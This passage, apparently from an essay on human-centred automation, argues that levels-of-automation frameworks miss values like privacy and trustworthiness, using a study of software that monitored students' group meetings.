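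Levels of automation also leave out values such as privacy. Alfredo and colleagues describe a study in which software monitored students' online group meetings. About half of the students felt more motivated, while half felt uncomfortable and under intense pressure. The software had the same level of automation for everyone, so no definition of that level could explain the difference. In other studies, people were especially wary of systems that used data on emotions or stress, which suggests that the type of data can matter as much as who makes the decisions.

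One response is to add another axis. According to Alfredo and colleagues, Renz and Vladova added trustworthiness to Shneiderman's chart in 2021. This includes a value that the original axes leave out, but someone then has to decide where "high" begins on another scale. Trustworthiness is probably harder than automation to reduce to one number, because it depends on accuracy, privacy, openness and who is asked to trust the system.

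The case for clearer definitions is strongest when researchers make claims about the effects of automation or compare systems. It is much weaker when someone uses a level of automation to judge whether a system is human-centred. A useful report on the meeting software would state who acts on the analysis and whether that person can correct it. It would separately describe what data the software collects, whether students agreed to the collection, and how many felt under pressure.
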